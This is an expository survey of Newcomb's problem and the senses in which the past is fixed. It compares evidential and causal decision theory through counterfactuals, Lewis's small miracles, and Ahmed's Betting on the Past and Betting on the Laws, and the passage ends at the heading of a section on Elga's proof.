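# The fixity of the past in Newcomb's problem

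## Newcomb's problem and the senses in which the past is fixed

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what they believe and want. William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a reliable predictor forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both. You know all of this except the prediction, and you care only about the money.

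| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers have never agreed on the answer. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39% favoured both boxes and 31% favoured one.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose performance would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives its formula in this form:

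V(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Sᵢ | A) × D(Sᵢ)

Here A is an act, the Sᵢ are its possible outcomes, and D(Sᵢ) is the desirability of an outcome, which in this case is simply its value in dollars. Cr stands for credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so Cr(Sᵢ | A) is your credence in the outcome on the condition that you perform the act. The sign Σᵢ means that you add up the results for all the outcomes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Then:

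V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor could be much less reliable than this. With these sums, taking one box has the higher expected value on EDT whenever the predictor's reliability exceeds 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act you expect to have the best effects, holding fixed whatever you cannot influence. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave it a standard formulation in 1978, using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be the case if something were different:

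U(A) = Σᵢ Cr(A □→ Sᵢ) × D(Sᵢ)

The expression A □→ Sᵢ abbreviates "if I were to do A, Sᵢ would obtain". The predictor filled the box or left it empty before you chose, so Gibbard and Harper reason that the million would be there on either choice or on neither. Call your credence that it is there p. The same p then goes into both sums:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

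If p is 0.5, the expected payoff is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. If p is 0.01, the figures are $10,000 and $11,000. Taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff by $1,000 whatever p is.

### The argument for both boxes

Written out in premises, the two-boxer's reasoning runs as follows.

1. The opaque box already holds the million or already holds nothing.
2. Nothing you do now can influence which.
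3. In comparing acts, you should hold fixed what you cannot influence.
4. With the contents held fixed, both boxes bring $1,000 more than one, whatever the contents are.

The argument concludes that you should take both boxes. Its fourth premise is a claim of causal dominance, where one act dominates another if it gives a better result whatever the facts outside your influence turn out to be. The restriction to facts outside your influence is important. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) contrasts the usual table with one whose columns are "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". If the predictor is correct, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If the predictor is mistaken, taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. The two-boxer has a good reason to reject this second table, but it repeats premise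 2. Because the prediction has already been made, your choice is what makes it correct or mistaken, so the table's columns are not outside your influence.

Premise 2 depends on how the predictor works, which most versions of the story leave out. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) imagines a predictor that examines people, looks up their history and exploits statistical patterns. Such a predictor could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. You deliberate after the box has been filled or left empty, and your deliberation has no effect on it, so Neal thinks you should clearly take both boxes. He argues that near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate your thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as functionalists would hold, you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation, and the simulation's choice does cause the box to be filled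 or left empty. In that case CDT also favours taking one box. The dispute about the past therefore concerns someone who is sure the prediction has already been made, which is how philosophers normally intend the problem.

### Three ways for the past to be fixed

Premise 1 establishes less than it appears to. You cannot change what is in the box, but Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, points out that in the literal sense you cannot change the future either, because tomorrow will be some one way and you cannot make it differ from itself. Ignorance does not distinguish the future from the past either, since nobody knows plenty of facts about history and we are not tempted to think of history as open. So if the past is fixed in a way that the future is not, "fixed" must mean something other than "unchangeable" or "known".

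The claim that the past is fixed could mean that no present act causes any past event (causal fixity), or that the past would have been the same whatever you did now (counterfactual fixity). It could also be advice that a person deciding what to do should treat the past as given (deliberative fixity). Premise 2 is about causes, premise 3 is about deliberation, and the calculation with a single p relied on a counterfactual claim that is not among the premises. Two-boxers usually switch between these senses without saying so, and most of the time this does no harm.

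Lewis holds that the contrast between an open future and a fixed past is "nothing else than the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence", and he analyses causation as a chain of such dependences. Dorst argues that counterfactual dependence can hold without causation. Suppose today is your only chance ever to visit the zoo, and consider the state you were in a year ago of being one year away from a visit. You were in that state if and only if you go today, so it depends counterfactually on your choice, but your choice does not cause it. The example is sound but somewhat weak, since being a year away from a visit is only nominally a fact about last year. The presence of banknotes in a box is a fact about the past in its own right, and showing that it depends on your choice without your causing it takes a different kind of counterfactual.

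### Backtracking and small miracles

A backtracking counterfactual is one on which the past would have been different if the present were. The standard illustration comes from Frank Jackson, and Khoo tells it at length in *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited*. Your friend Smith stands on the roof of a twenty-storey building with bare concrete below. He is rational, can see the concrete and doesn't want to die, so he steps back from the ledge. You say with relief that if he had jumped, he would have died. Beth disagrees. She says Smith would never have jumped without a net, so if he had jumped, there would already have been a net and he would have lived. Her reasoning is a backtracking argument, and its conclusion rests on the backtracking counterfactual about the net.

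Lewis thinks Beth's way of speaking is intelligible, because counterfactuals are vague and context settles how we resolve the vagueness. On his view, we ordinarily keep the past as it was and work forward, but a speaker who argues as Beth does can get listeners to adopt a reading that lets the past differ for a while. The phrase "there would have to have been" is often a sign of this reading. Evidence from psychology fits this view. In an experiment that Khoo cites, Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues described a network in which A causes B and C, and either B or C is enough to cause D. They then asked whether D would have occurred if B had not, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). The average answer was 0.5 among people who got this question first and 0 among those who had first considered whether A would have occurred.

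In Newcomb's problem, the two readings support different choices. If we hold the past fixed, a person who takes both boxes and gets $1,000 would have gotten nothing by taking only the opaque box. On a backtracking reading, the predictor would have foreseen the different choice, so the same person would have gotten $1 million.

Determinism makes it harder to dismiss the backtracking reading as a conversational trick. It is the thesis that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, asks what would have been the case if you had blinked once more than you did while reading a certain sentence. Surely the distant past would have been the same and the laws of nature would still have been true. But under determinism, the distant past and the laws jointly entail the number of times you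 actually blinked. If both had stood, you would have blinked that number of times and also once more, which is a contradiction. A different act therefore requires either a different past or a breach of the laws. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, notes that if we said instead that nothing at all would have been different, CDT would always give every option the same utility, and no choice would ever be irrational.

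According to Lewis, if you had acted otherwise, history would have been exactly the same until shortly before the act. Then a small miracle, a slight breach of the actual laws, would have occurred, probably somewhere in your head, and events would have led lawfully from there to the different act. This follows from how he ranks possible worlds by their similarity to ours. The most important criterion is avoiding large, widespread breaches of law. The second is maximising the region of space and time in which the facts match exactly, and the third is avoiding even small breaches. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. If the laws are deterministic, a world where you act differently without any breach would differ from ours throughout its history, so a world with one tiny breach and a long exact match is closer. In Smith's case, the closest world in which he jumps is one where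 a small miracle occurs in his brain, no net appears, and he dies.

On Lewis's view, you are able to do something that would require a miracle just before your act, but he does not credit anyone with the power to work miracles. He also allows a short transition before the act in which the recent past differs, because a match lying a foot from the striking surface needs time to get there before it can be struck. A prediction made yesterday comes well before any such transition, so in the closest world where you choose differently, the predictor is wrong about you. Dorr rejects the miracle and would rather keep the laws and let the distant past differ very slightly. Arif Ahmed challenges CDT on this same ground with his bet on the past.

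### From counterfactuals to choice

Lewis set backtracking aside because he was interested in the ordinary reading. In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, Horgan (1981) argues that Newcomb's problem is one of the special contexts in which the backtracking reading is appropriate. On this reading, if you took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would get the million. With the 99% predictor, the credences in Gibbard and Harper's formula then become 0.99 and 0.01, so the formula yields EDT's figures and recommends taking one box, although their theory was built to recommend taking both.

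Dorst reaches a similar result without requiring a special context. He thinks a reliable predictor must be right in nearly all the nearby possible worlds where you face the choice, because if you believed it was wrong in many of them, you couldn't be confident that it was right in yours. It follows that in the nearest world where you take one box, it predicted that you would. A defender of Lewis can reply that, on Lewis's ranking, the nearest world where you choose otherwise contains a small miracle after the prediction, and nobody supposes that their own world contains such a miracle. You can therefore be quite sure that the predictor is right in a world without miracles and still grant that a miracle would have made its prediction wrong.

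Horgan and Lewis therefore read the same sentence differently, and Fischer (2001) observes in *Critical Notice* that neither has an obvious way to win. John Martin Fischer tries to avoid the dispute by granting the backtracking counterfactuals. He argues that an agent can still only do what would extend the actual past, so the only reasons that bear on a decision are those found in possible worlds that share that past. If the million is in the box, it is there in every world you can now bring about, and you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If the million is not in the box, it is missing from every world you can bring about, and you again do better by taking both. This argument relies on deliberative fixity but not on counterfactual fixity.

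Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, thinks the combination is inconsistent. If I have an option, and a certain world would be actual if I took it, then surely I have access to that world, since I need only take the option. I can take one box, and I can take both. So if the backtracking counterfactuals are true, I have access to a world with the million and to a world without it, and Fischer's claim that only one of these is open to me is false. The only escape Carlson sees is to make the range of worlds open to me depend on what I choose, which he finds very implausible.

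Fischer (2001) replies in *Newcomb's problem* that Carlson confuses the worlds that would be accessible with the worlds that actually are accessible. Fischer describes a man who, after a childhood trauma, cannot bring himself to pick up a snake. If he were to pick one up, the trauma would never have happened. It does not follow that he has access to a world without the trauma. In general, Fischer says, the closest worlds in which I act are the ones that make a counterfactual true, and they need not be the same as the worlds I can reach, which are those that extend the actual past.

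That seems enough to clear Fischer of contradiction, but it is less convincing as support for two-boxing. The man in the example can't pick up the snake, whereas everyone in this exchange agrees that you can take one box or both. Fischer has to say that you can take both, but that your reasons for doing so come from a different world than the one that would result if you did. A one-boxer will ask why that different world should count.

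*Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?* (Fischer and Pendergraft 2013) gives the example of Sam, who on Monday saw a boy badly hurt on an icy pavement. Sam is so sensitive that if he were to decide on Tuesday to go skating, the accident would not have happened. He obviously should not go skating for the boy's sake. Fischer and Pendergraft's explanation is that Sam can only add to a past that contains the accident.

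Helen Beebee has doubted the example on behalf of compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist under determinism. She argues that backtracking counterfactuals of the required kind are rarer than Fischer supposes, and that a deliberating agent could not know them to be true before deciding. This has some force against Sam, who might more reasonably conclude, if he finds himself drawn to the rink, that he is less sensitive than he thought. It has less force in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's record gives you evidence about what it foresaw on either choice. Mackie, in *Ability, Relevant Possibilities, and the Fixity of the Past*, suspects that Fischer equivocates on "accessible", and argues that even if he does not, a separate principle about practical reasoning, the Knowledge Principle, defeats his argument. Sam knows that the boy fell, whereas you do not know whether the million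 is there. Skating for the boy's sake may be absurd more because Sam knows about the accident than because it is in the past.

### A predictor that cannot err

Fischer's approach supports taking both boxes if the predictor is merely inerrant but one box if it is infallible, an odd consequence that he welcomes. An inerrant predictor never in fact makes a mistake, but it could. Whatever it predicted, there is a possible world with the same past in which you do the other thing, so the argument for taking both boxes succeeds. An infallible predictor makes no mistake in any possible world, so you can only take the number of boxes it predicted. The two acts can't then be compared within a shared past, and neither dominates. Fischer says that since you don't know which act is possible for you, you may reasonably ask in which case you would be better off, and the answer is the case in which you take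 one box.

Jordan Howard Sobel, whose book Fischer was reviewing, calls this "doubly strange". An agent who is sure that only one act is possible can wonder what he is going to do, but has no decision to make. And by Fischer's principle, whatever the agent does should count as rational by default, since it leads to the best world open to him. Fischer answers that someone can choose without having alternatives, and can weigh the reasons for going through each of two doors while knowing that one of them is locked.

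Even if Fischer is right about that, the asymmetry is hard to accept. Suppose two people are both certain that the predictor has predicted their choice correctly, the first because it never errs and the second because it cannot err. They agree on how much money to expect from each act, yet he advises the first to take both boxes and the second to take only one.

Determinism makes matters worse for Fischer's defence of two-boxing. The principle that Fischer and Pendergraft defend holds both the past and the laws fixed, and under determinism only one act is compatible with both, whoever the predictor is. With no alternative act to compare, the dominance argument no longer applies. Fischer's argument can therefore help only an agent whose choice the past and the laws leave open, whereas Lewis's small miracles were also meant for agents in a deterministic world.

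### Noonan's objection to the two-boxer's aim

In *Two-boxing is irrational*, Noonan allows Gibbard and Harper to read their counterfactuals without backtracking, but questions what a two-boxer could be trying to achieve. Someone who has decided to take both boxes cannot be aiming to get the most money, since they expect $1,000 and think a million almost certain conditional on taking one box. Their only remaining aim is to get more than they would get if they took one box. Noonan holds that such a "would" aim justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it generates some plainly statable aim that the act fulfils.

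Noonan illustrates the principle with a businessman who wants only to do better than his rival would have done in his place. He can choose an easy deal worth $900,000, an honest but laborious one worth $2 million, or a dishonest one worth $3 million. He believes the rival would have made $1 million, so his aim generates the plain aim of making more than $1 million. This rules out the easy deal but gives him no reason to prefer either of the others. The committed two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty and that one-boxing would bring nothing, so the corresponding plain aim is to get more than nothing. But Noonan says one-boxing would serve that aim as well, because the two-boxer still cannot deny that if he takes one box he will get more than nothing.

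The last step is the doubtful one. Noonan allows that once you are certain you will take both boxes, your credence in getting a million on the condition that you take one is undefined, and "cannot deny" is then weak support. A two-boxer may also reject the principle outright and say that choosing between acts simply is comparing what each would bring about. Lewis said openly that counterfactuals are what convince two-boxers. Noonan does establish that the mere wish for more money does not support premise 3. Fischer's version dispenses with counterfactuals but is in the same position, since "more than in the other world I could have reached" is no plainer an aim than the one Noonan rejects.

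## Ahmed's bet on the past

Premise 3 of the two-boxer's argument was that when comparing acts, you should hold fixed what you cannot influence. The Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed attacks this premise with a case in which he expects one-boxers and two-boxers to agree about what to do. He presented it in an article, *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), and in chapter 5 of his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), where he calls it Betting on the Past.

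Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it, and Alice must take one of two bets. P is true if the past state of the world makes Alice take Bet 2, and false otherwise.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suppose Alice is certain of determinism. If she takes Bet 2, the past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She never wins or loses $10, because either outcome would require her to act differently from how the past determined she would.

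CDT nevertheless takes those cells into account. Let c be Alice's credence in P. She cannot influence the past, so the same c goes into both sums:

U(Bet 1) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

U(Bet 2) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

CDT values Bet 1 at $9 more than Bet 2, whatever c is. EDT uses Alice's credence in P conditional on each act, which is 0 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2, so it values the bets at −$1 and $1 and recommends Bet 2. CDT recommends a bet that Alice is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win, and Ahmed concludes that CDT "stands refuted".

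The argument depends on a descriptive premise (CDT recommends Bet 1), a normative premise (Bet 2 is the right choice), and soft determinism, the view that determinism is true and that people still choose freely.

Soft determinism causes the least trouble. It need not be true, since decision theory judges agents by what they believe, and many people who believe in determinism still ask what they should do. A follower of Lewis cannot reasonably exclude such people, because Lewis meant his small miracles to cover choices in a deterministic world. As Kment notes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Ahmed stipulates only that Alice is highly confident of determinism, not that she is certain. If P means that the past and the laws together necessitate Bet 2, then Bet 1 loses $1 whether or not determinism is true, while Bet 2 wins $1 if determinism is true and loses $10 if it is not.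 EDT therefore favours Bet 2 as long as Alice's credence in determinism, given that she takes Bet 2, is above 9/11, or about 82%.

### Does causal decision theory recommend Bet 1?

Using a single c assumes that P would have the same truth value whichever bet Alice took. Lewis's account of counterfactuals supports this assumption. Say P is true and Alice takes Bet 2. If she had taken Bet 1, the distant past would have been the same, a small miracle would have occurred shortly before her choice, and P would still have been true, so she would have won $10. The calculation therefore counts in Bet 1's favor a prize that Alice could win only if the laws were broken.

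Dorr's account keeps the laws and lets the distant past differ slightly. On this account, P would have been false if Alice had taken Bet 1, and a version of CDT that uses Dorr's counterfactuals recommends Bet 2. Ahmed objects that a theory should not be called causal if it relies on the past depending non-causally on the present. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, a commentary on Ahmed's chapter, Schwarz (2021) prefers Dorr's theory to EDT but shares some of this unease. He reasons that if P would have been true but not because of anything Alice did, then nothing good results from her taking Bet 2, and it is hard to see what recommends it. The descriptive premise therefore holds for CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals, the usual combination, but not for every theory that a causalist might adopt.

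Schwarz identifies the underlying difficulty in an earlier piece, *Decision-making under determinism*. You can influence neither the distant past nor the laws of nature, but under determinism, holding both fixed leaves only one possible act, with no alternative to compare it with. Fischer's argument had the same problem. Nobody in a deterministic world can therefore follow premise 3 to the letter, and CDT as Ahmed understands it holds the past fixed but not the laws.

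### What the bet is about

Schwarz's main complaint is that Ahmed words P in three different ways and that readers carry their judgment about one wording over to another.

In the book's first version, which Ahmed calls approximate, the proposition on Bob's slip is that the past is such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2. Schwarz doubts that this is outside her control. It implies that she will take Bet 2 and that this will not be a matter of chance, and arguably nothing more. She can make it false by taking Bet 1. Even if she in fact takes Bet 2, had she taken Bet 1 the past would surely not have caused her to take Bet 2. CDT then recommends Bet 2, as Ahmed does.

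In the article, P becomes the proposition that the true laws of the actual world, together with the state of the world 10,000 years ago, entail that she takes Bet 2. Schwarz uses another pair of bets to show the problem with the word "actual". Let Q be the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. A bet on Q wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 if it is false. A bet against Q wins $10 if Q is false and loses $1 if it is true. Q must be true, so you intend to bet on it. But if you had bet against it, your bet would have been different from how it actually is, so Q would have been false and you would have won $10. CDT therefore seems to advise you to bet against a logical truth.

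His diagnosis is that the sentence expresses two propositions. One is true in every possible world, since in any world everything is as it is there. The other is true only in this world, because every other world differs from it in some detail. You cannot lose a bet on the first, but a bet on the second is a terrible idea unless you know exactly which world you live in. We understand the offer as a bet on the first, then switch to the second when we ask what would have happened.

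The article's P allows the same switch between readings. On the first reading, it is practically the same as the wording on Bob's slip, and Alice controls whether it is true. Kment explicitly adopts the other reading, on which "the actual world" refers to our world even when we discuss what would have happened in a different one. That justifies the calculation for Bet 1, but our confidence that Bet 2 is a sure winner came from the first reading. Kment could answer that whichever world is Alice's, Bet 1 loses in it, and that this should be enough to deter her from taking the bet.

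In the book's final version, P is the proposition that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with a particular system of laws S, entails that Alice takes Bet 2. Schwarz says that ideally we would replace this with a long list of possible ancient states, so that P mentioned neither Alice nor the laws. This P really is about the distant past. But the change creates a problem for Ahmed, since Alice is now certain to lose Bet 1 only if she is certain that S is true.

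Settling the bet is also a problem, because Bob cannot inspect the world as it was 10,000 years ago. Ahmed suggests that Bob could watch which bet Alice takes and infer whether P is true. But then her winnings depend on her act and not on the past, so she should take Bet 2, and CDT would agree. Late in both the article and the book, Ahmed responds by dropping the payments and supposing that the agent just cares whether P is true.

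In Schwarz's version of that case, you strongly want the ancient state of the world to have been one that, together with S, entails that you will lower your hand. You also like raising your hand. Ahmed thinks you should obviously lower it. Schwarz has no strong intuition, but leans towards raising it, which corresponds to Bet 1. To him P looks like a prediction that you will lower your hand. It would be good news if somebody had made that prediction, but you can't control whether they did, only whether you do something you enjoy.

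### Is Bet 2 the right choice?

These objections challenge the combination of the two main premises. When Bob decides the payout by watching what Alice does, Bet 2 is clearly right and CDT recommends it. When P is strictly about the distant past, CDT can recommend Bet 1, but a two-boxer may willingly accept that recommendation.

Not everyone who sympathises with CDT is willing to take Bet 1. Kment, who thinks Newcomb's problem favours CDT, finds the bet self-undermining because taking it is much like betting that you are not taking it. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, also side with Ahmed here, and add the case of Simone, who has a credence of 0.99 in a proposition H about the past. If she accepts a bet on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. If she refuses, nothing happens. She knows that H and the laws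 together determine that she will refuse. CDT multiplies the car's value by 0.99 and recommends accepting, although she can only lose $10 by doing so. Sandgren and Williamson call this wishful, since she would be hoping for a result that requires different laws. They ask "die-hard" causalists, who would have her bet anyway, in what sense she ought to do so if she is not free to break the laws.

Simone's case is more counterintuitive than Ahmed's. If she accepts, H is false, and with H false she would have been better off refusing. If Alice takes Bet 1, P is false, but she can at least defend her choice, because with P false Bet 2 would have cost her another $9. On the other hand, CDT's advice to Simone depends on her credence in H, which should fall sharply as she becomes sure that she will accept. Once it is below about 0.1%, CDT recommends refusing. For Alice, CDT recommends Bet 1 at every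 value of c.

### The parallel with Newcomb's problem

Sandgren and Williamson observe that Betting on the Past has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so CDT recommends Bet 1 for the same reason it recommends taking both boxes. P corresponds to the favourable prediction, and choosing Bet 1 corresponds to taking the second box. Whichever bet Alice takes, she is $11 better off if P is true, and whether or not P is true, she is $9 better off with Bet 1. In Newcomb's problem, you are $1,000,000 better off if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and $1,000 better off if you take the second box.

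A two-boxer who wants to take Bet 2 must therefore find a difference between the cases. One candidate is that a fallible predictor is sometimes wrong, so a few two-boxers leave with $1,001,000, whereas in a deterministic world nobody ever collects Alice's $10. Ahmed's own proposal in the book allows dominance reasoning only when the relevant facts are independent of your options under the laws of nature as well as causally. P fails that test, but a prediction that is right 99% of the time may pass it, since the laws need not tie the prediction to your act. Someone could accept Ahmed's restriction, take Bet 2 and still take both boxes, the combination that Sandgren and Williamson defend.

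In a part of the chapter called "The openness of the past", Ahmed draws the larger conclusion that a deliberating agent should see the choice as one between whole worlds that differ in their pasts as well as their futures. We usually picture a decision as a fork in a road, with one stretch behind us and several ahead. Ahmed would have us picture roads that were "separate all along". The differences in the past are usually microphysical and nobody cares about them, but in this case Alice has bet money on them.

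None of this requires Alice to change or cause the past. In the previous section's terms, Ahmed does not dispute causal fixity but rejects deliberative fixity. His picture is natural for a determinist who rejects miracles, and Dorr's account of counterfactuals leads to a similar one. The picture does not by itself commit a two-boxer to counting the banknotes among the differences that matter. To reach that conclusion, Ahmed also needs EDT, the claim that a strong enough correlation between your act and a past fact is a reason to act on that correlation.

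### Which opportunities count

Ahmed's most direct argument for one-boxing is the old one that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000. The standard reply is that two-boxers never had the chance to get rich. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of your opportunities from doing well because of your decisions, and on this view one-boxers owe their money to their opportunities.

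Ahmed takes up the reply in *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), a collection of essays that he edited. He agrees that a fair comparison must be between people with the same opportunities, but he distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. You have a C-opportunity to get a prize if you get it through what you do, or if you would have had a real chance of it by acting differently. A proposition represents an E-opportunity for you if your confidence in it varies with what you currently intend to do. Among people with the same C-opportunities, two-boxers are always $1,000 richer than one-boxers. With a fallible predictor, everyone facing the boxes has the same E-opportunities, and among them the one-boxers are far richer on average. Ahmed thinks a fair comparison is between people with the same E-opportunities.

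Jack Spencer, reviewing the collection, is unconvinced, because we can improve someone's E-opportunities just by deluding them. Even if poor Americans had no way of becoming rich, we could give them the E-opportunity by persuading them that hard work would make them rich. He also thinks a person choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 clearly has better opportunities than a person choosing between $1,000 and nothing. The first point is a good objection to E-opportunities as an account of what people can achieve. But C-opportunities are odd too. In Betting on the Past, Lewis's account of counterfactuals implies that everyone who takes Bet 2 in a deterministic world had a C-opportunity to win $10, though nobody there has ever won it.

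Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, thinks neither side can win this argument. He borrows an example from Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If you hear that it will, betting on the Red Sox wins you $2 instead of $1, and if you hear that it won't, betting on them loses you $1 instead of $2. Someone who follows EDT therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who follows CDT bets on the Yankees and makes an average of 70 cents. Ahmed replies that what counts is the return you can foresee from your evidence when you choose. Schwarz thinks this amounts to assuming EDT. He prefers to compare only agents for whom everything outside their control is the same,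 but admits that this equally assumes CDT.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to break this stalemate by borrowing a judgment about opportunities from the debate on free will. In one kind of Frankfurt case, named after Harry Frankfurt, a neurosurgeon called Black has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a pattern that must occur a few seconds before Jones can decide to vote for McCain, but that does not guarantee this decision. If the pattern occurs, Black steps in and makes Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama unprompted. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

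Ahmed changes the case in stages until the buttons pay money. Pressing O always pays $1,000. If the chip detects the pattern that must come before pressing M, Black arranges for either button to pay an additional million. This is a Newcomb problem with M as the one-boxing option. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. By the earlier reasoning, Black has deprived him of any opportunity to press M without getting the million. But Black did nothing to stop him from pressing M, so Jones had an opportunity to press it and therefore an opportunity to get the million.

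The claim that Jones can press M is open to question, because the pattern was absent and without it he will not choose M in the next few seconds. Ahmed replies that Jones might still choose M later. A two-boxer can also reverse the argument and conclude that Black never removed Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain. Ahmed acknowledges this, since he claims only that the two judgments must be accepted or rejected together.

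### Does one-boxing cause the prediction?

Everyone discussed so far agrees that your choice does not cause the prediction. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, another chapter of the collection, ask what entitles a two-boxer to say so. Ordinarily, A causes B if and only if it would make sense for someone who wanted B to do A. Objectivists hold that doing A for the sake of B makes sense because A causes B, while subjectivists hold that A counts as a cause of B because doing A for the sake of B makes sense.

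Their test case comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett. In it, he has said "Click!" before opening each envelope for months, no envelope has contained a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. In 1954 Dummett thought it would then be rational to keep saying the word. He thought it would work by preventing anyone from having sent a bill the day before, not by turning a bill into a letter from a friend. If saying "Click!" costs tuppence, this is a Newcomb problem. Dummett called the connection "quasi-causal" in 1954, but by 1964 he was calling this kind of connection backwards causation. If the connection counts as backwards causation, CDT tells him to pay the tuppence.

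A two-boxer has to resist the second label, and Price and Liu see two ways she might try. She can appeal to a test that is independent of rational choice, for example that causes never come after their effects, but then she must explain why sensible action should always respect it. Or she can use rational choice to decide what causes what, but then she cannot know whether one-boxing causes the prediction until she knows whether it is rational, and she cannot use CDT to find out. Appealing to counterfactuals doesn't help, because the one-boxer will insist that if you had taken one box, the money would have been there. That counterfactual backtracks in time, but the two sides disagree about whether it also runs against the direction of causation.

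Price and Liu do not treat every correlation as a cause. Suppose a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. People who give up smoking to avoid cancer will have the gene as often as those who carry on, so they gain nothing, whereas people who take one box to get the million do get it. Price and Liu think this difference is enough to separate the two cases. They compare the two-boxer to someone who sees in a trustworthy crystal ball that a fair coin will land tails and still bets on heads at even odds. Lewis, though a committed two-boxer, would have let the crystal ball override the known chance.

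Spencer offers causalists a way to accept the objectivist side of the dilemma. On this view, rationality consists in maximising your expectation of an option's actual value, which is whatever would result if you chose it. If two-boxing causally dominates, you can infer that its actual value is higher, which explains why you should prefer it. Spencer leaves open whether this notion of actual value is defensible. It also depends on the word "would", whose meaning Price and Liu have already disputed. But Price and Liu's own test, who ends up richer, is no more neutral, because Schwarz and Spencer reject it as a measure of good choosing.

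Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, points out that some contributors define a Newcomb problem as one where EDT and CDT disagree, so by that definition Price and Liu are not describing a Newcomb problem. Their view would have a similar effect on Ahmed's bet. If taking Bet 2 is the sensible way to get P, then on the subjectivist account it causes the past to have been as P describes. CDT would then recommend Bet 2, and the descriptive premise would be false. This agency theory of causation supports the choices Ahmed wants in both problems without refuting CDT, so he had reason to include it among the objections he answered in the 2014 article.

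## Betting on the laws, and how causal decision theorists reply

Ahmed presents a companion case, Betting on the Laws, in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws of nature and have no exceptions. You are confident of D and must now either affirm it by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down. Being right is worth 1 to you, being wrong is worth 0, and you care about nothing else. You are certain that your answer does not influence the laws or the distant past.

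Surely you should affirm D, but Kment proves that CDT with Lewis's small miracles always permits you to deny it. Suppose that if you affirmed D, you would be right. D is then true in the closest world where you affirm it. On Lewis's account, that world and the closest world where you deny D were both in the same state yesterday as ours. If D were true in both, they would obey the same deterministic laws, and since they matched yesterday, they would match at all times. You would then give the same answer in both. But you affirm D in one and deny it in the other, so D is false in the world where you deny it, and your denial there is right. Denying D would therefore be right whenever affirming it would be, so denying it has at least as high an expected value.

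The main possibilities look like this.

| | If you affirmed D | If you denied D |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and you in fact affirm it | right | right |
| D is true and you in fact deny it | wrong | wrong |
| D is false whatever you do | wrong | right |

Affirming and denying D do equally well in the first two rows, so your confidence in D gives you no reason to affirm it. McNamara points out in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that if you give any credence to the last row, CDT requires you to deny D. Schwarz's objection to the wording of P does not apply here, because D is an ordinary scientific theory.

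Holding the laws fixed instead of the past is an easy repair that gives the answers Ahmed wants in both of his cases, but it fails in a mirror image of the law bet that Gallow describes. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in state c. Bet a pays $10 if it began in c and nothing otherwise, while bet b pays $1 if it began in c and $11 otherwise. You should obviously take a, since you are certain that a will pay $10 and b only $1. But if the laws are held fixed, the initial state would have been different had you chosen differently. Someone who takes a and wins $10 would then have won $11 with b, and someone who takes b and wins $1 would have won nothing with a, so CDT prefers b.

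### Elga's proof

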